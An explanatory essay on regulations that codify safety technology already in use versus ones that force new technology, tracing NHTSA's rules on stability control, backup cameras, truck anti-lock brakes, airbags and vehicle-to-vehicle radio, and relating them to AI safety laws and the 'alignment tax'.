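# Safety mandates that codify technology already in use, from stability control to AI safety laws

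## What it means for a mandate to codify existing practice

Governments often make a safety device compulsory after manufacturers have begun to fit it on their own. The two best documented cases are American car rules issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety standards. In April 2007, NHTSA required new light vehicles to have electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels automatically when a car starts to skid or fails to turn. Manufacturers already intended to put ESC in 71% of their model year 2011 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). In 2014, NHTSA issued a rule requiring backup cameras, which took full effect in 2018. NHTSA projected in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) that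 73% of new vehicles would have a camera by that year.

About seven in ten new vehicles were on course to have stability control before the law required it, so it isn't obvious what such a law adds. It may extend the technology to the other three, or they might have gotten it a few years later anyway. AI regulation now raises the same question. Legislators in the United States and Europe have adopted or proposed safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and several of those companies had already announced some of the testing and reporting that the rules cover.

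### Codifying and forcing

A codifying rule turns into a legal requirement what a large part of the industry already does or has announced it will do. Firms cannot meet a technology-forcing rule without developing or deploying technology they would not otherwise have brought to market. Most rules fall somewhere between these two extremes.

Scholars disagree about which mandates count as technology-forcing. Gerard and Lave, in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), require a standard that "cannot be met with existing technology". The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses a slightly broader definition, in which the technology may exist, but only as an experiment or a pilot, and the regulator sets a limit and a deadline without specifying how to meet them. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration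 and Deference* (2017), use a much broader one. They count any innovation that manufacturers, "left to their own devices, would not pursue", including devices that already exist and that everyone agrees belong in a car. Their test is whether adoption is driven by the regulator or by customers, competitors and the fear of lawsuits.

The wide definition is the useful one for working out what a rule adds, because a law that gets an existing technique into products changes as much as one that gets a new technique invented. A finished technique can stay in the laboratory for years because nobody will pay for it.

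Emissions control offers examples of both mandates that codify existing technology and mandates that require something new. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. According to the National Research Council, the county's lawyers told him that any such requirement would be void until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market. Under that rule, the law can only codify existing technology, which leaves manufacturers little reason to develop any. In 1970 Congress instead required new cars to cut their main pollutants by 90% by 1975, with no clear idea how they would do it. Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, accepted that this might mean asking industry for what seemed impossible at the time. The government later postponed the deadline for the full cut, but the share of new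 light vehicles sold in the United States with catalytic converters still rose from zero in model year 1974 to about 81% in 1975.

Mandates that force new technology can also fail or stall. Gerard and Lave compare the catalytic converter with the airbag, which took nearly 20 years to become compulsory after the government first tried to require it in 1969. They attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process rather than the device's cost or complexity.

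European regulators required new emissions technology only after it had succeeded in the American market. The same hardware can therefore be required by a technology-forcing rule in one country and a codifying rule in another. Whether a rule is forcing or codifying depends on when and where it is adopted, not on how advanced the device is.

### Three ways to place a rule on the scale

The obvious measure is the share of products that already have the feature, but that share depends on the date chosen. ESC was in 29% of model year 2006 vehicles, so the 2007 rule looks fairly demanding compared with the cars then on sale, and much less so compared with manufacturers' plans for 2011. Plans are the better comparison when a rule takes effect years after publication, provided that the firms would have kept to them without the rule and did not make them because they expected it.

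A feature can be common while the version that the law requires is rare, so it also helps to know what share of existing systems would pass the official test. Mashaw and Harfst report that 98% of existing ESC systems would have passed, which makes that mandate close to pure codification. By contrast, when NHTSA proposed requiring tire-pressure warnings in 2001, 67% of cars and light trucks already had the anti-lock brakes that the cheaper kind of warning relied on. But the agency tested four of these cheaper systems, and none met either of the two sets of criteria it was proposing.

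The remaining measure is how much the rule costs firms beyond what they already planned to spend. NHTSA estimated that a full ESC system, including the anti-lock brakes it depends on, cost $479 a vehicle. The rule itself added an average of $58, because manufacturers were going to put both on most vehicles anyway. That still came to about $985 million a year across the industry, and it fell on the manufacturers furthest from compliance. This measure comes closest to showing whether the law made firms do something they would otherwise have avoided, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. NHTSA treats manufacturers' production plans as trade secrets, and Mashaw and Harfst could not get the ESC plans from the agency even years after the rule had taken full effect.

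### How a technology spreads

The share of new products that have a feature often follows an S-shaped curve over time. Uptake is slow at first, while the device is expensive and only luxury models carry it. ESC, for example, started out in Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars. Uptake then speeds up, partly because costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. For cameras, NHTSA assumed that every doubling of cumulative production took 7% off the unit cost, so ten doublings would roughly halve it. Other products can also help, since a car that already has a navigation screen needs only the camera. Manufacturers that leave out a feature their competitors include also run a legal risk, because courts judge design-defect claims against industry practice, as Mashaw and Harfst point out. Uptake slows again when only the cheapest models and the most reluctant firms are left.

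The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the speed of uptake, K is its final level, which can be below 100%, and t₀ is the year in which uptake reaches half of K. Uptake of anti-lock brakes on American light vehicles stayed at about 63% for several years around 2002. No rule required wider use, and NHTSA judged at the time that a manufacturer would gain no market advantage by fitting more.

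Worse, figures from the steep part of the curve are little help in estimating the ceiling. Suppose a feature goes from 30% of new cars to 70% in five years. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 75% can both pass through those points. Five years later, the first has reached 93% and the second has levelled off at 75%. A regulator who has to decide now, with only the first two figures, cannot tell which curve the industry is on.

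### Frozen and rising baselines

A rule's attributable effect is the difference between the outcome with the rule and the baseline, which is an estimate of what firms would have done without it. Nobody can observe the baseline once the rule exists, so the attributable effect depends a good deal on how the analyst estimates the baseline.

In a hypothetical market, makers sell 10 million new cars a year, 70% of them have a certain safety device, and the device prevents one death for every 10,000 cars that carry it. A new rule then requires the device on every new car. Under a frozen baseline, the share of new cars with the device would have stayed at 70% indefinitely without the rule, while under a rising baseline it would have climbed by ten points a year until it reached 100%.

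| Model year under the rule | Share with the rule | Frozen baseline | Cars added | Rising baseline | Cars added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 3 million | 80% | 2 million |
| 2 | 100% | 70% | 3 million | 90% | 1 million |
| 3 | 100% | 70% | 3 million | 100% | 0 |
| 4 to 10, each year | 100% | 70% | 3 million | 100% | 0 |
| Ten-year total | | | 30 million | | 3 million |

The rule prevents 3,000 deaths over ten model years if uptake would have stayed frozen without it, but only 300 if uptake would have kept rising. If uptake would have climbed to 90% and then stalled, as uptake of anti-lock brakes did, the rule adds the device to 11 million cars and prevents 1,100 deaths.

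NHTSA used a frozen baseline for ESC, assuming that without a mandate the share of new vehicles equipped with it would stay at 71%. Mashaw and Harfst object that makers were unlikely to have stopped there. The agency's habit has some merit because it relies on what firms have told the regulator rather than on guesses, and Mashaw and Harfst admit that they have no independent data for a confident projection either. The frozen figure may be about right for the first year or two, but over a decade it becomes a bold prediction that adoption will stop rising in the year the data end.

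A baseline can also give a rule too little credit. Firms that expect a rule may fit the device early, since adding it during a redesign is cheaper than adding it later. The rule would then be responsible for some of the observed 70%, even though the baseline counts it as existing practice. When the camera rule came out, the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, said that companies were installing the technology because of consumer demand. In its own analysis, NHTSA leaned toward that explanation too but said it could not rule out that firms were anticipating the rule, so it also analyzed a second baseline of 59%.

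### What a codifying rule can still do

Even when use of a technology is already rising steeply without a mandate, a mandate can still have an effect. There are four possible effects, and evidence could support or contradict each one.

1. It can reach the last firms sooner. Safety features tend to start in expensive cars and work their way down, so a deadline mostly helps people who buy cheap ones. Mashaw and Harfst, who doubt that NHTSA's recent rules achieved much, grant them this. The thing to look for is the gap between the date when the last makers complied and the date when the trend would have brought them in.

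2. It can stop firms from withdrawing a feature, or from letting it get worse. NHTSA gave this as a reason for the camera rule: without minimum requirements it could not ensure that future systems would stay effective, even if current ones passed. A few pages later the same document argues that makers were unlikely to drop cameras anyway, because customers expected them and lawyers would notice. Both can be true, since quality can slip while the feature stays on the brochure. But the case for this function really needs examples of firms backing out where no rule held them.

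3. It can fix a common test. Some early stability systems braked only two wheels and could not correct a car that plowed straight on through a bend. Four-wheel systems could. Until there is an agreed definition and a way to check it, a buyer who reads "stability control" on a window sticker has no way of knowing which kind is in the car, and neither does anyone who tries to count how far the technology has spread.

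4. It can make a promise enforceable. Industries often announce joint commitments, and NHTSA has come to rely on them, along with guidelines and statements of best practice. No court will enforce any of these. A firm that misses its own target suffers some embarrassment, while a firm that breaks a federal standard faces a recall. How much this is worth depends on how often firms break such promises, which is a matter of record in some industries and guesswork in others.

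### How NHTSA makes a standard

A 1966 law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable, use objective terms and meet a need for safety. NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes comments from manufacturers, suppliers, safety groups and the public, and then issues a final rule that responds to them. During this process, the White House budget office reviews the costs and benefits of major rules. The final rule usually includes a phase-in, which requires a rising share of each maker's new products to comply. Opponents can challenge the rule in court before anyone has to comply, and judges can strike it down if they find it arbitrary or impracticable.

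In Mashaw and Harfst's account of the tire-pressure rule, Congress ordered the rule in 2000 and NHTSA proposed one in 2001. NHTSA's draft of the final rule would eventually have allowed only sensors inside the tires. The budget office preferred cheaper systems that worked through the brakes, although these detected only about half of all cases of low pressure. The 2002 rule let automakers choose between the two for the first few years. Consumer and safety groups sued. In 2003 a federal appeals court struck down the cheaper option, and NHTSA reissued the rule without it in 2005.

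Experienced regulators have a reason to prefer rules that codify existing practice. If most of the industry already meets a standard, few companies will sue over it, and a court will have trouble calling it impracticable.

### The terms for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, often by the amount of computation used in training. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or to check that it does. The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or loss of capability that a developer incurs by using such a method.

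The tax is related to the cost measure for cars, but not identical to it. Suppose that a second AI system checks everything a model does before the action goes through. The check imposes a tax because it takes computing power and slows the product down. A developer may still accept that tax willingly, because customers want reliable software or because an accident would be expensive. A law that requires the check then adds nothing to what that developer already planned to do, so it codifies existing practice. The law forces a change only where the tax is higher than developers would accept without it. Some methods may carry no net tax. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers also makes it more pleasant to use, so a company would do it even without considering safety.

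Adoption of AI safety practices is harder to measure than adoption of car technology. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the share that follows a given practice moves in jumps of ten or twenty points, and a smooth S-curve is a poor guide to what the next company will do. A safety framework is also a document, and outsiders can check whether it contains the sections a law lists, much as they can check whether a car has a camera. It is much harder for them to tell whether the developer follows the framework when a launch date is near.

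## Truck anti-lock brakes, airbags and vehicle-to-vehicle radio: rules written before the market moved

NHTSA's first rules were far more ambitious than its stability control and camera standards. Congress passed the 1966 vehicle safety law partly to make manufacturers develop equipment they had no plans to sell, and for about a decade the agency tried to do that. Its experience with truck brakes and airbags explains much of its later preference for requiring technology already on the market. Vehicle-to-vehicle radio is the main recent case in which it again tried to require technology before the market had adopted it.

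### The truck brake standard

A heavy truck needs much more road to stop than a car does, and it can skid or jackknife if its wheels lock under hard braking. In 1970, federal regulators proposed requiring trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet on a dry surface, without leaving a 12-foot lane and without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The proposal did not name a device, but regulators expected manufacturers to use anti-lock brakes, which many airliners already had and trucks did not. On a truck, a small computer on each axle senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake.

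In 1972, NHTSA called its required stopping distances "well within the state of the art" and refused manufacturers' requests for longer ones. It then lengthened them three times in a row. The figures below up to 1978 come from *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Judge Ely, 1978), the appeals court opinion that struck the distances down. Later figures, for loaded truck tractors, come from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009).

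| Year | Longest permitted stop from 60 mph | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 (proposal) | 217 feet | |
| 1971 | 245 feet | Friction of the test surface |
| 1974 | 258 feet | Variation among mass-produced brakes |
| 1975 | 277 feet | Room for less powerful front brakes |
| 1976 | 293 feet | Poor handling of some new trucks |
| 1978 | No limit | Court ruling |
| 1995 | 355 feet | Return of stopping limits, alongside a separate anti-lock rule |
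| 2009 | 250 feet, for most tractors | Better brakes already on sale |

With steady braking, a truck that barely met the 1976 limit would still be going about 31 mph at the point where the 1970 proposal required it to have stopped.

The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975, three years later than first planned. Some trucks could already stop within the limits, but serious problems began with mass production. Many models needed stronger front brakes as well as anti-lock computers, and one manufacturer told NHTSA it had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. When the anti-lock system failed, the stronger front brakes could pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife, so a new truck with a broken system might be more dangerous than an old one.

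The anti-lock systems broke often. In a small spot check of its trailers, the trucking company Consolidated Freightways found 65% of the devices malfunctioning, and General Motors found 59% out of action in its own small check. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Greyhound disconnected the anti-lock devices on its new buses when they arrived.

PACCAR, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and two trade associations challenged the standard in court and won in April 1978. The judges agreed that heavy trucks needed better brakes and that NHTSA's goals were reasonable, but objected that the agency had not found out whether the new brakes worked on the road. More than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA had done no compliance testing. Its evidence of reliability consisted of some manufacturers' testimony, a lack of reported crashes and its own tests of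 three tractor-trailers. The court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances and told the agency it could not require anti-lock brakes again without convincing data from vehicles in use.

Levin (1978), writing for NHTSA in *FMVSS Interpretation*, told a trailer maker that other parts of the standard remained in force. But manufacturers could now comply without anti-lock brakes.

### No rule without data, no data without a rule

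American manufacturers then stopped developing and producing anti-lock brakes for heavy vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst quote NHTSA's figures for one manufacturer, A-C Sparkplug, which made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and about 500 a year by 1984.

The numbers cover a single firm, but they suggest that almost no one would have bought the system without the rule. Truck owners had little reason to. Witnesses at NHTSA's 1975 hearing said the system added $1,200 to $1,500 to the cost of a truck, and much of the benefit goes to other people on the road. In 2006, 75% of the people killed in crashes involving large trucks were in another vehicle, according to NHTSA. The faulty systems of 1975 had probably put buyers off too, so a reliable version might have sold better. In 1979, one truck owner asked through his senator whether the government would reimburse him for the no-lockup part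 of his brakes, according to NHTSA's reply.

NHTSA now needed records from trucks that used anti-lock brakes before it could require the brakes. But few truck owners would pay for them voluntarily, so those records would not exist until the agency required the brakes. Los Angeles County had faced the same obstacle with emission controls in the 1950s.

The impasse ended because manufacturers kept working on anti-lock brakes abroad, where the ruling had no force. By 1991, NHTSA could report to Congress that Europe had 1.5 million anti-lock units and Australia had 900,000, which manufacturers described as generally reliable. Congress told the agency to take up truck brakes again. NHTSA also ran its own large study on American truck fleets.

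NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) required anti-lock brakes on heavy vehicles, starting with truck tractors in 1997. The agency explained at length that the 1978 ruling no longer prevented such a requirement because anti-lock brakes were in everyday use around the world, the fleet study had found them reliable, and the new rule did not call for the powerful front brakes that had made a failure so dangerous. Mashaw and Harfst point out that the rule in effect required the technology that a European directive already demanded. The requirement had begun as a technology-forcing rule, but by 1995, 25 years after the first proposal, it codified technology already in use.

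There is a good case that the original standard was premature and that the court was right. Trucks built to the standard had been on the road for three years by the time of the ruling, and most of the field data the judges saw were unfavorable. The 1966 law required NHTSA to carry out or commission research. If the agency had done a fleet study like the later one in the early 1970s, it might have found the electrical faults before anyone had to buy the brakes.

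Striking down the requirement is harder to defend. Some of the trucks built to the standard handled well, which NHTSA took as proof that the technology was feasible. Suppliers with a guaranteed market would have had a strong incentive to fix the rest. Ely wrote that the agency must revise its timetable when manufacturers show that they need more time. A postponement would have preserved that market, much as the catalytic converter survived the delay to its deadline. The ruling instead removed the incentive to improve the product, and the American evidence stopped accumulating.

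The 2009 rule, one of eight major rules that NHTSA issued between 2003 and 2013, cut the stopping distance allowed for most tractors by 30%, to roughly what the agency had wanted in 1971. It required no new technology, since larger drum brakes or disc brakes were enough and some trucks on the road already complied. Truck makers still asked for a smaller cut for only the standard three-axle models. NHTSA kept the 30% cut for nearly all tractors but allowed four years instead of two for the types that were harder to modify to comply. The agency predicted that the shorter distances would eventually save 227 lives a year, but in a 2015 review it could not find a statistical link between the change and fewer deaths, according to Mashaw and Harfst.

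### Airbags

Frontal airbags had a similar shortage of early buyers. Through Standard 208, NHTSA tried to require "passive" restraints, which protect people without their having to buckle up. American and foreign carmakers challenged the rule in another federal appeals court. In an opinion by Judge Peck (1972), the court threw out most of the rule because it found the test procedure was not objective enough.

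According to Mashaw and Harfst, the ruling left only one option, an ignition interlock that kept a car from starting until the occupants had fastened their belts. Carmakers put interlocks in their 1974 models, and drivers hated them. Congress banned the device that year, although its supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives annually. When NHTSA later revived the passive restraint requirement, carmakers chose automatic belts that people could easily unbuckle. The Reagan administration then withdrew the requirement, arguing that people would unbuckle the belts. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, partly because the agency had not explained why it couldn't insist on airbags.

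Airbags were available throughout this dispute. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the prospect of a mandate drove their early development, and that they were ready for mass production many years before a rule put them into large numbers of cars. Until then the market was tiny, and without NHTSA's persistence the airbag industry might have disappeared. Buyers came to want airbags only after seeing them work. If that is right, an earlier rule that forced the technology helped create the consumer demand that later codifying rules relied on.

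One estimate is that the delay in requiring airbags led to thousands of deaths. It was given without a calculation, but the order of magnitude is easy to check. A delay of n years pushes the whole adoption curve back by n years, so the number of added deaths is about n times the number of lives the device saves each year once most cars have it. NHTSA credited airbags with saving 2,473 lives in 2002, when many older cars still had none. At that rate, a two-year delay leads to about 5,000 deaths. This assumes that an airbag from the 1970s would have worked as well as a later one, which may be too optimistic.

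### Why NHTSA began to follow

NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, but its later rules drew fewer challenges. Mashaw and Harfst count 12 industry challenges in the agency's first twenty years and seven challenges of any kind in the next thirty. No major carmaker or carmakers' association brought any of those seven, and four came from people who wanted stricter rules.

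The law pushed the agency this way. Standards must be practicable, and judges in the 1970s wanted real-world evidence that they were. That evidence already exists for equipment that most new cars have. For anything newer, NHTSA has to argue from prototypes and forecasts against manufacturers who know the engineering better. A company that already complies has little reason to sue and may welcome a rule that imposes the same cost on its competitors.

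The defeats also changed the agency internally. By 1978, new procedures had shifted control of rulemaking from safety engineers to lawyers and cost-benefit analysts. NHTSA sent the head of its rulemaking office, an enthusiast for forcing technology, to a remote research facility in Ohio.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said NHTSA had gone on issuing plenty of regulations after its losses and that, by his count, any one rule had only about a 2% chance of ending up in court. Mashaw and Harfst reply that an agency that avoids rules worth fighting over will face few lawsuits. The counts fit both accounts, so individual decisions are better evidence, and some favor Mashaw and Harfst. When NHTSA was writing a 2011 rule to stop people from being thrown out through side windows, the main carmakers'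 association cited the 1972 airbag ruling in objecting to the coverage of convertibles. NHTSA left convertibles out. In 2013 it issued voluntary guidelines on distracting dashboard screens instead of a rule, partly because a rule needs repeatable, objective tests and drivers differ.

Besides fearing the courts, NHTSA had learned from the ignition interlock that Congress would turn on it if drivers were angry enough, and White House economists began reviewing the costs of its rules in the 1970s. Still, the agency has not always waited for most of the market to adopt a technology before requiring it. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015) required stability control on truck tractors, although NHTSA expected only about 34% of new ones to have it in 2018 without the rule, well below the 71% baseline for cars. The technology was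 already on sale, though, so NHTSA did not have to defend an untried device.

### Vehicle-to-vehicle radio

Some safety equipment may never reach even 34% of the market without a rule. With vehicle-to-vehicle radio, each car broadcasts its speed, heading and braking up to ten times a second, and nearby cars use this to warn their drivers of a likely crash. The signal has a range of at least 300 meters. It can pass around corners and through other vehicles, so it is particularly useful at intersections, where a camera or radar may not detect the other car in time.

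The first person to buy a car with vehicle-to-vehicle radio gains almost nothing, because no other car is sending or receiving. If a share p of cars on the road have the radio and cars meet at random, a buyer's car will meet another equipped car in a share p of its encounters. Across all traffic, both cars have the radio in only p² of encounters, which is 1% when 10% of cars have it and 25% when half do. Because Americans keep their cars for many years, these shares would stay low for a long time even if every new car had a radio.

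NHTSA (2014) concluded in a preliminary notice that no single manufacturer would have an incentive to build cars that could communicate with other cars when no others had the technology. The agency expanded this argument in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). Anyone who buys the radio also protects the people in every other car that has one, but gets no payment for it. Buyers will therefore purchase fewer radios than would be best for everyone together, as may also happen with AI alignment methods that customers will not pay for. Radios from different makers must also work together, which requires a common standard. Even Mashaw and Harfst agree that the market could not achieve this alone.

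NHTSA proposed to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in all new cars and light trucks. It specified a short-range radio technology called DSRC and allowed alternatives only if they could communicate with it. Manufacturers would decide which warning systems to build using the radios. The agency estimated that two of these systems could together prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than 1,000 deaths a year. The eventual cost would be $2.2 billion to $5 billion a year, or roughly $135 to $300 per vehicle, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*.

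More than 100 organizations commented on the proposal, including carmakers and wireless companies. Most of them broadly supported a mandate, so industry opposition was not why the proposal failed. Most of the roughly 350 individuals who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the use of radio frequencies, opened 45 of the 75 megahertz set aside for vehicle communications to unlicensed devices. It also required most of the remaining spectrum to switch from DSRC to a newer technology based on cellular networks. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, explaining in the Federal Register (2023) that it could not reasonably revise the rule at that time, given the new technology and the changed frequencies. It added that vehicle communication systems still held "tremendous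 promise" and that it would keep watching them.

If NHTSA had finished the rule in 2017, manufacturers might have spent three years installing radios that the FCC was about to make obsolete, so this can look like another premature rule. But a mandate could also have protected the technology, because the FCC might have hesitated to take the frequencies away from millions of cars that were using them. The proposal sat unfinished for almost four years and could not offer that protection.

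Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA's plans for 2015 to 2017 contained only one other rule on avoiding crashes. It would have required speed limiters on heavy trucks, which the American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade group, had requested. NHTSA proposed the rule in 2016 with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies. FMCSA and NHTSA (2025) withdrew that proposal too, citing policy and safety concerns and gaps in the data on its costs and benefits.

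## Electronic stability control: the 2007 standard

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a skidding driver whether or not any other car has it, unlike vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which is nearly useless to its first buyer. Manufacturers could therefore sell ESC without a mandate, and many were already doing so in 2005, when Congress passed a transportation law requiring NHTSA to reduce rollovers through "stability enhancing technologies" and to issue a final rule by April 2009. NHTSA proposed a rule in September 2006 and issued the final version seven months later, two years before the deadline. The new standard, No. 126, covered cars, vans, SUVs, pickups and buses with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds.

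### How the system works

A car can go out of control in a bend in two ways. If the rear tires slide, the car turns too sharply and spins (oversteer). If the front tires slide, the car turns too little and drifts toward the outside of the bend (understeer). ESC detects both by comparing how fast the car is rotating with how fast it should be rotating.

NHTSA explains the comparison with a car following a large circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes 10 seconds to go halfway around, it turns through 180 degrees in that time, so it rotates at 18 degrees per second. This is its yaw rate. For a car that is not sliding, the computer can work out the yaw rate from the speed v and the sideways acceleration a:

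radius of the circle = v² / a

expected yaw rate = v / radius = a / v

A car traveling at 10 meters per second (22 mph) with a sideways acceleration of 3.14 meters per second squared should be turning at 0.314 radians, or 18 degrees, per second. If the yaw sensor measures 25 degrees per second instead, the rear has begun to slide. Another sensor measures the angle of the steering wheel, which shows where the driver is trying to go.

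The computer then corrects the car's heading by braking a single wheel. In a left-hand bend, it stops a spin by braking the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the car is not turning enough, it brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose further left. It can also cut engine power and apply the other brakes to slow the car. The driver only has to steer in the intended direction. Without ESC, an expert might stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but few drivers manage that in a panic. Braking one wheel also works near the limit of the tires' grip, where steering has lost much of its effect.

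ESC cannot increase a tire's grip on the road, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. The system also does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep.

### The crash evidence

To measure the benefit, NHTSA compared crashes of particular models before and after they got ESC. The two groups had not done the same amount of driving, so the agency used a control group of crashes that ESC could hardly have prevented, such as being hit from behind. These were the figures for fatal SUV crashes from 1997 to 2004:

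| | Without ESC | With ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle rollovers | 106 | 9 |
| Control group | 153 | 109 |

The reduction is 1 − (9/106) / (109/153), or 88%.

Records from seven states, mostly of non-fatal crashes, gave similar results. ESC cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs, and single-vehicle rollovers by 71% and 84%. It had a much smaller effect on collisions with other vehicles.

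Some of these estimates were imprecise. The 90% confidence range for the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes of cars ran from 20% to 51%. Many of the vehicles studied were luxury models, and none were pickups or minivans, so NHTSA had to assume that ESC would work about as well in other vehicles. But other evidence supported the estimates. The University of Iowa put 120 ordinary drivers in a simulator and had them face a car backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and 6 of 179 with it. Studies in Europe and Japan also found large reductions in crashes.

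NHTSA had nothing like this when it defended its truck brake standard in 1978. It had this for the ESC standard because carmakers had been selling ESC voluntarily for years.

The agency estimated from the crash data that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It reached the low figure by assuming that ESC works no better in SUVs and other light trucks than in cars, and by leaving out collisions between vehicles.

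### A phase-in built from manufacturers' plans

In April 2006, NHTSA asked seven manufacturers how many vehicles they planned to equip with ESC. Six answered, with plans covering about 87% of the market, and the agency estimated the rest from the models then on sale. The table combines those plans, from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007), with the minimum share each manufacturer had to reach.

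| Model year | New vehicles with ESC | Proposed minimum | Final minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | | |
| 2004 | 16% | | |
| 2005 | 19% | | |
| 2006 | 29% | | |
| 2007 | 42% (planned) | | |
| 2008 | 52% (planned) | | |
| 2009 | 60% (planned) | 30% | 55% |
| 2010 | 64% (planned) | 60% | 75% |
| 2011 | 71% (planned) | 90% | 95% |
| 2012 | | 100% | 100% |

The proposed minimum for 2009 was only half of what the industry as a whole already planned. After reading the public comments and reviewing the plans again, NHTSA raised the minimums from 30, 60 and 90% to 55, 75 and 95%. This carried little risk of opposition because manufacturers that exceeded the minimum in one year earned credits toward later years, and only one of the six that had shared their plans would have to do more than it intended, in 2010 and 2011.

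NHTSA explained that it mainly wanted to let manufacturers comply by making optional ESC standard, and to avoid forcing them to add ESC to any model for which they had not planned to offer it even as an option. The 95% figure for 2011 spared them from redesigning a few models that they were about to discontinue.

NHTSA also considered requiring the same percentages without credits, which would have pushed two or three of the six manufacturers beyond their plans each year. It estimated that this would have saved about 1,000 to 1,600 more lives than the chosen schedule over the lifetimes of the vehicles built in those three years, at a lower cost per life saved. The estimates left out the cost of redesigning models early, which could have been considerable. The agency also worried that a jump in gasoline prices might upset sales forecasts and leave a manufacturer short of the required percentage.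 Still, it chose the schedule that manufacturers could mostly meet with the cars they already planned to build, even though the stricter one looked better in its own estimates.

NHTSA made a similar concession on dashboard lights and switches, postponing the requirements for them until September 2011. Manufacturers used various symbols and switches for ESC, many of which did not meet the proposed requirements. If those requirements had applied from the start, vehicles with good stability control would not have earned credits.

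### A definition from engineers, a test from existing cars

The standard lists what the system must contain and sets a driving test. NHTSA took most of the list from a 2004 definition by the Society of Automotive Engineers, which writes technical standards for the industry. A compliant system must brake each of the four wheels separately, measure the yaw rate, estimate sideways sliding, monitor the steering wheel and limit both oversteer and understeer. It must work at all speeds above about 9 mph. NHTSA added engine control, which is also part of the society's definition, after safety groups pointed out that most cars in the agency's crash study had it.

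According to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a review by Congress's audit agency, the driving test had no industry standard. NHTSA began with 12 possible maneuvers and settled on one called the "sine with dwell", which resembles a violent swerve around an obstacle. The car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there briefly and brings it back to straight. The machine repeats this with larger and larger turns, and most cars without ESC eventually spin.

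To pass, a car must have a yaw rate (its speed of rotation) of no more than 35% of the peak 1 second after the wheel is straight again, and no more than 20% after 1.75 seconds. A car that barely responded to the steering would easily meet these limits, so the standard also requires the car to have moved at least 6 feet sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, or 5 feet for heavier vehicles.

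NHTSA developed these criteria on new vehicles from 2005 and 2006, and expected about 98% of vehicles that already had ESC to comply. Carmakers' associations cited that figure while asking the agency for an easier sideways-movement requirement. They said that temperature and track surface affected the results, so manufacturers needed a larger margin for error. But none of the 62 vehicles that they or NHTSA had tested failed that requirement. The only new vehicle in NHTSA's own research to fail the spin criteria was also the most advanced, with a computer that could adjust the steering as well as the brakes.

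Two parts suppliers, BorgWarner and Delphi, objected to writing existing equipment into law. They argued that steering, suspension or drivetrain systems might one day keep a car stable as well as brakes do, and they wanted NHTSA to specify the result and let engineers choose the method. NHTSA replied that no one had shown that these alternatives saved lives. It also feared that a manufacturer could tune a car to pass one narrow test without giving it real stability control. That fear had some basis, since seven makers of diesel engines had settled with the US government in 1998 over engines that met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the highway.

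The agency admitted that its definition might hold back future inventions, and it invited anyone with a better system to petition for a change. Codifying existing technology carries this risk, but I think accepting it was reasonable because stability control was so effective.

### Why there was no test for understeer

The standard requires ESC to limit understeer but includes no test of whether it does. Safety groups called such a requirement unenforceable, and BorgWarner said NHTSA should either write a test or drop the requirement.

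NHTSA replied that no suitable test for understeer existed. Published tests measured the mild understeer that engineers build into every car for normal driving, when ESC does not intervene. The agency thought it would take several more years of research to develop a test for severe understeer, in which the car plows straight on with the wheel turned. Manufacturers often program SUVs not to correct understeer on dry roads, because the correction might tip the vehicle over. The test would therefore need a slippery surface, but the grip of wet asphalt changes with wind, sun and temperature. Basalt tile is slick, but it is very expensive, and no basalt test pad in the country was large enough. The tile is also almost as slippery as ice, so manufacturers who tuned their systems to pass on it might make them worse on an ordinary wet road.

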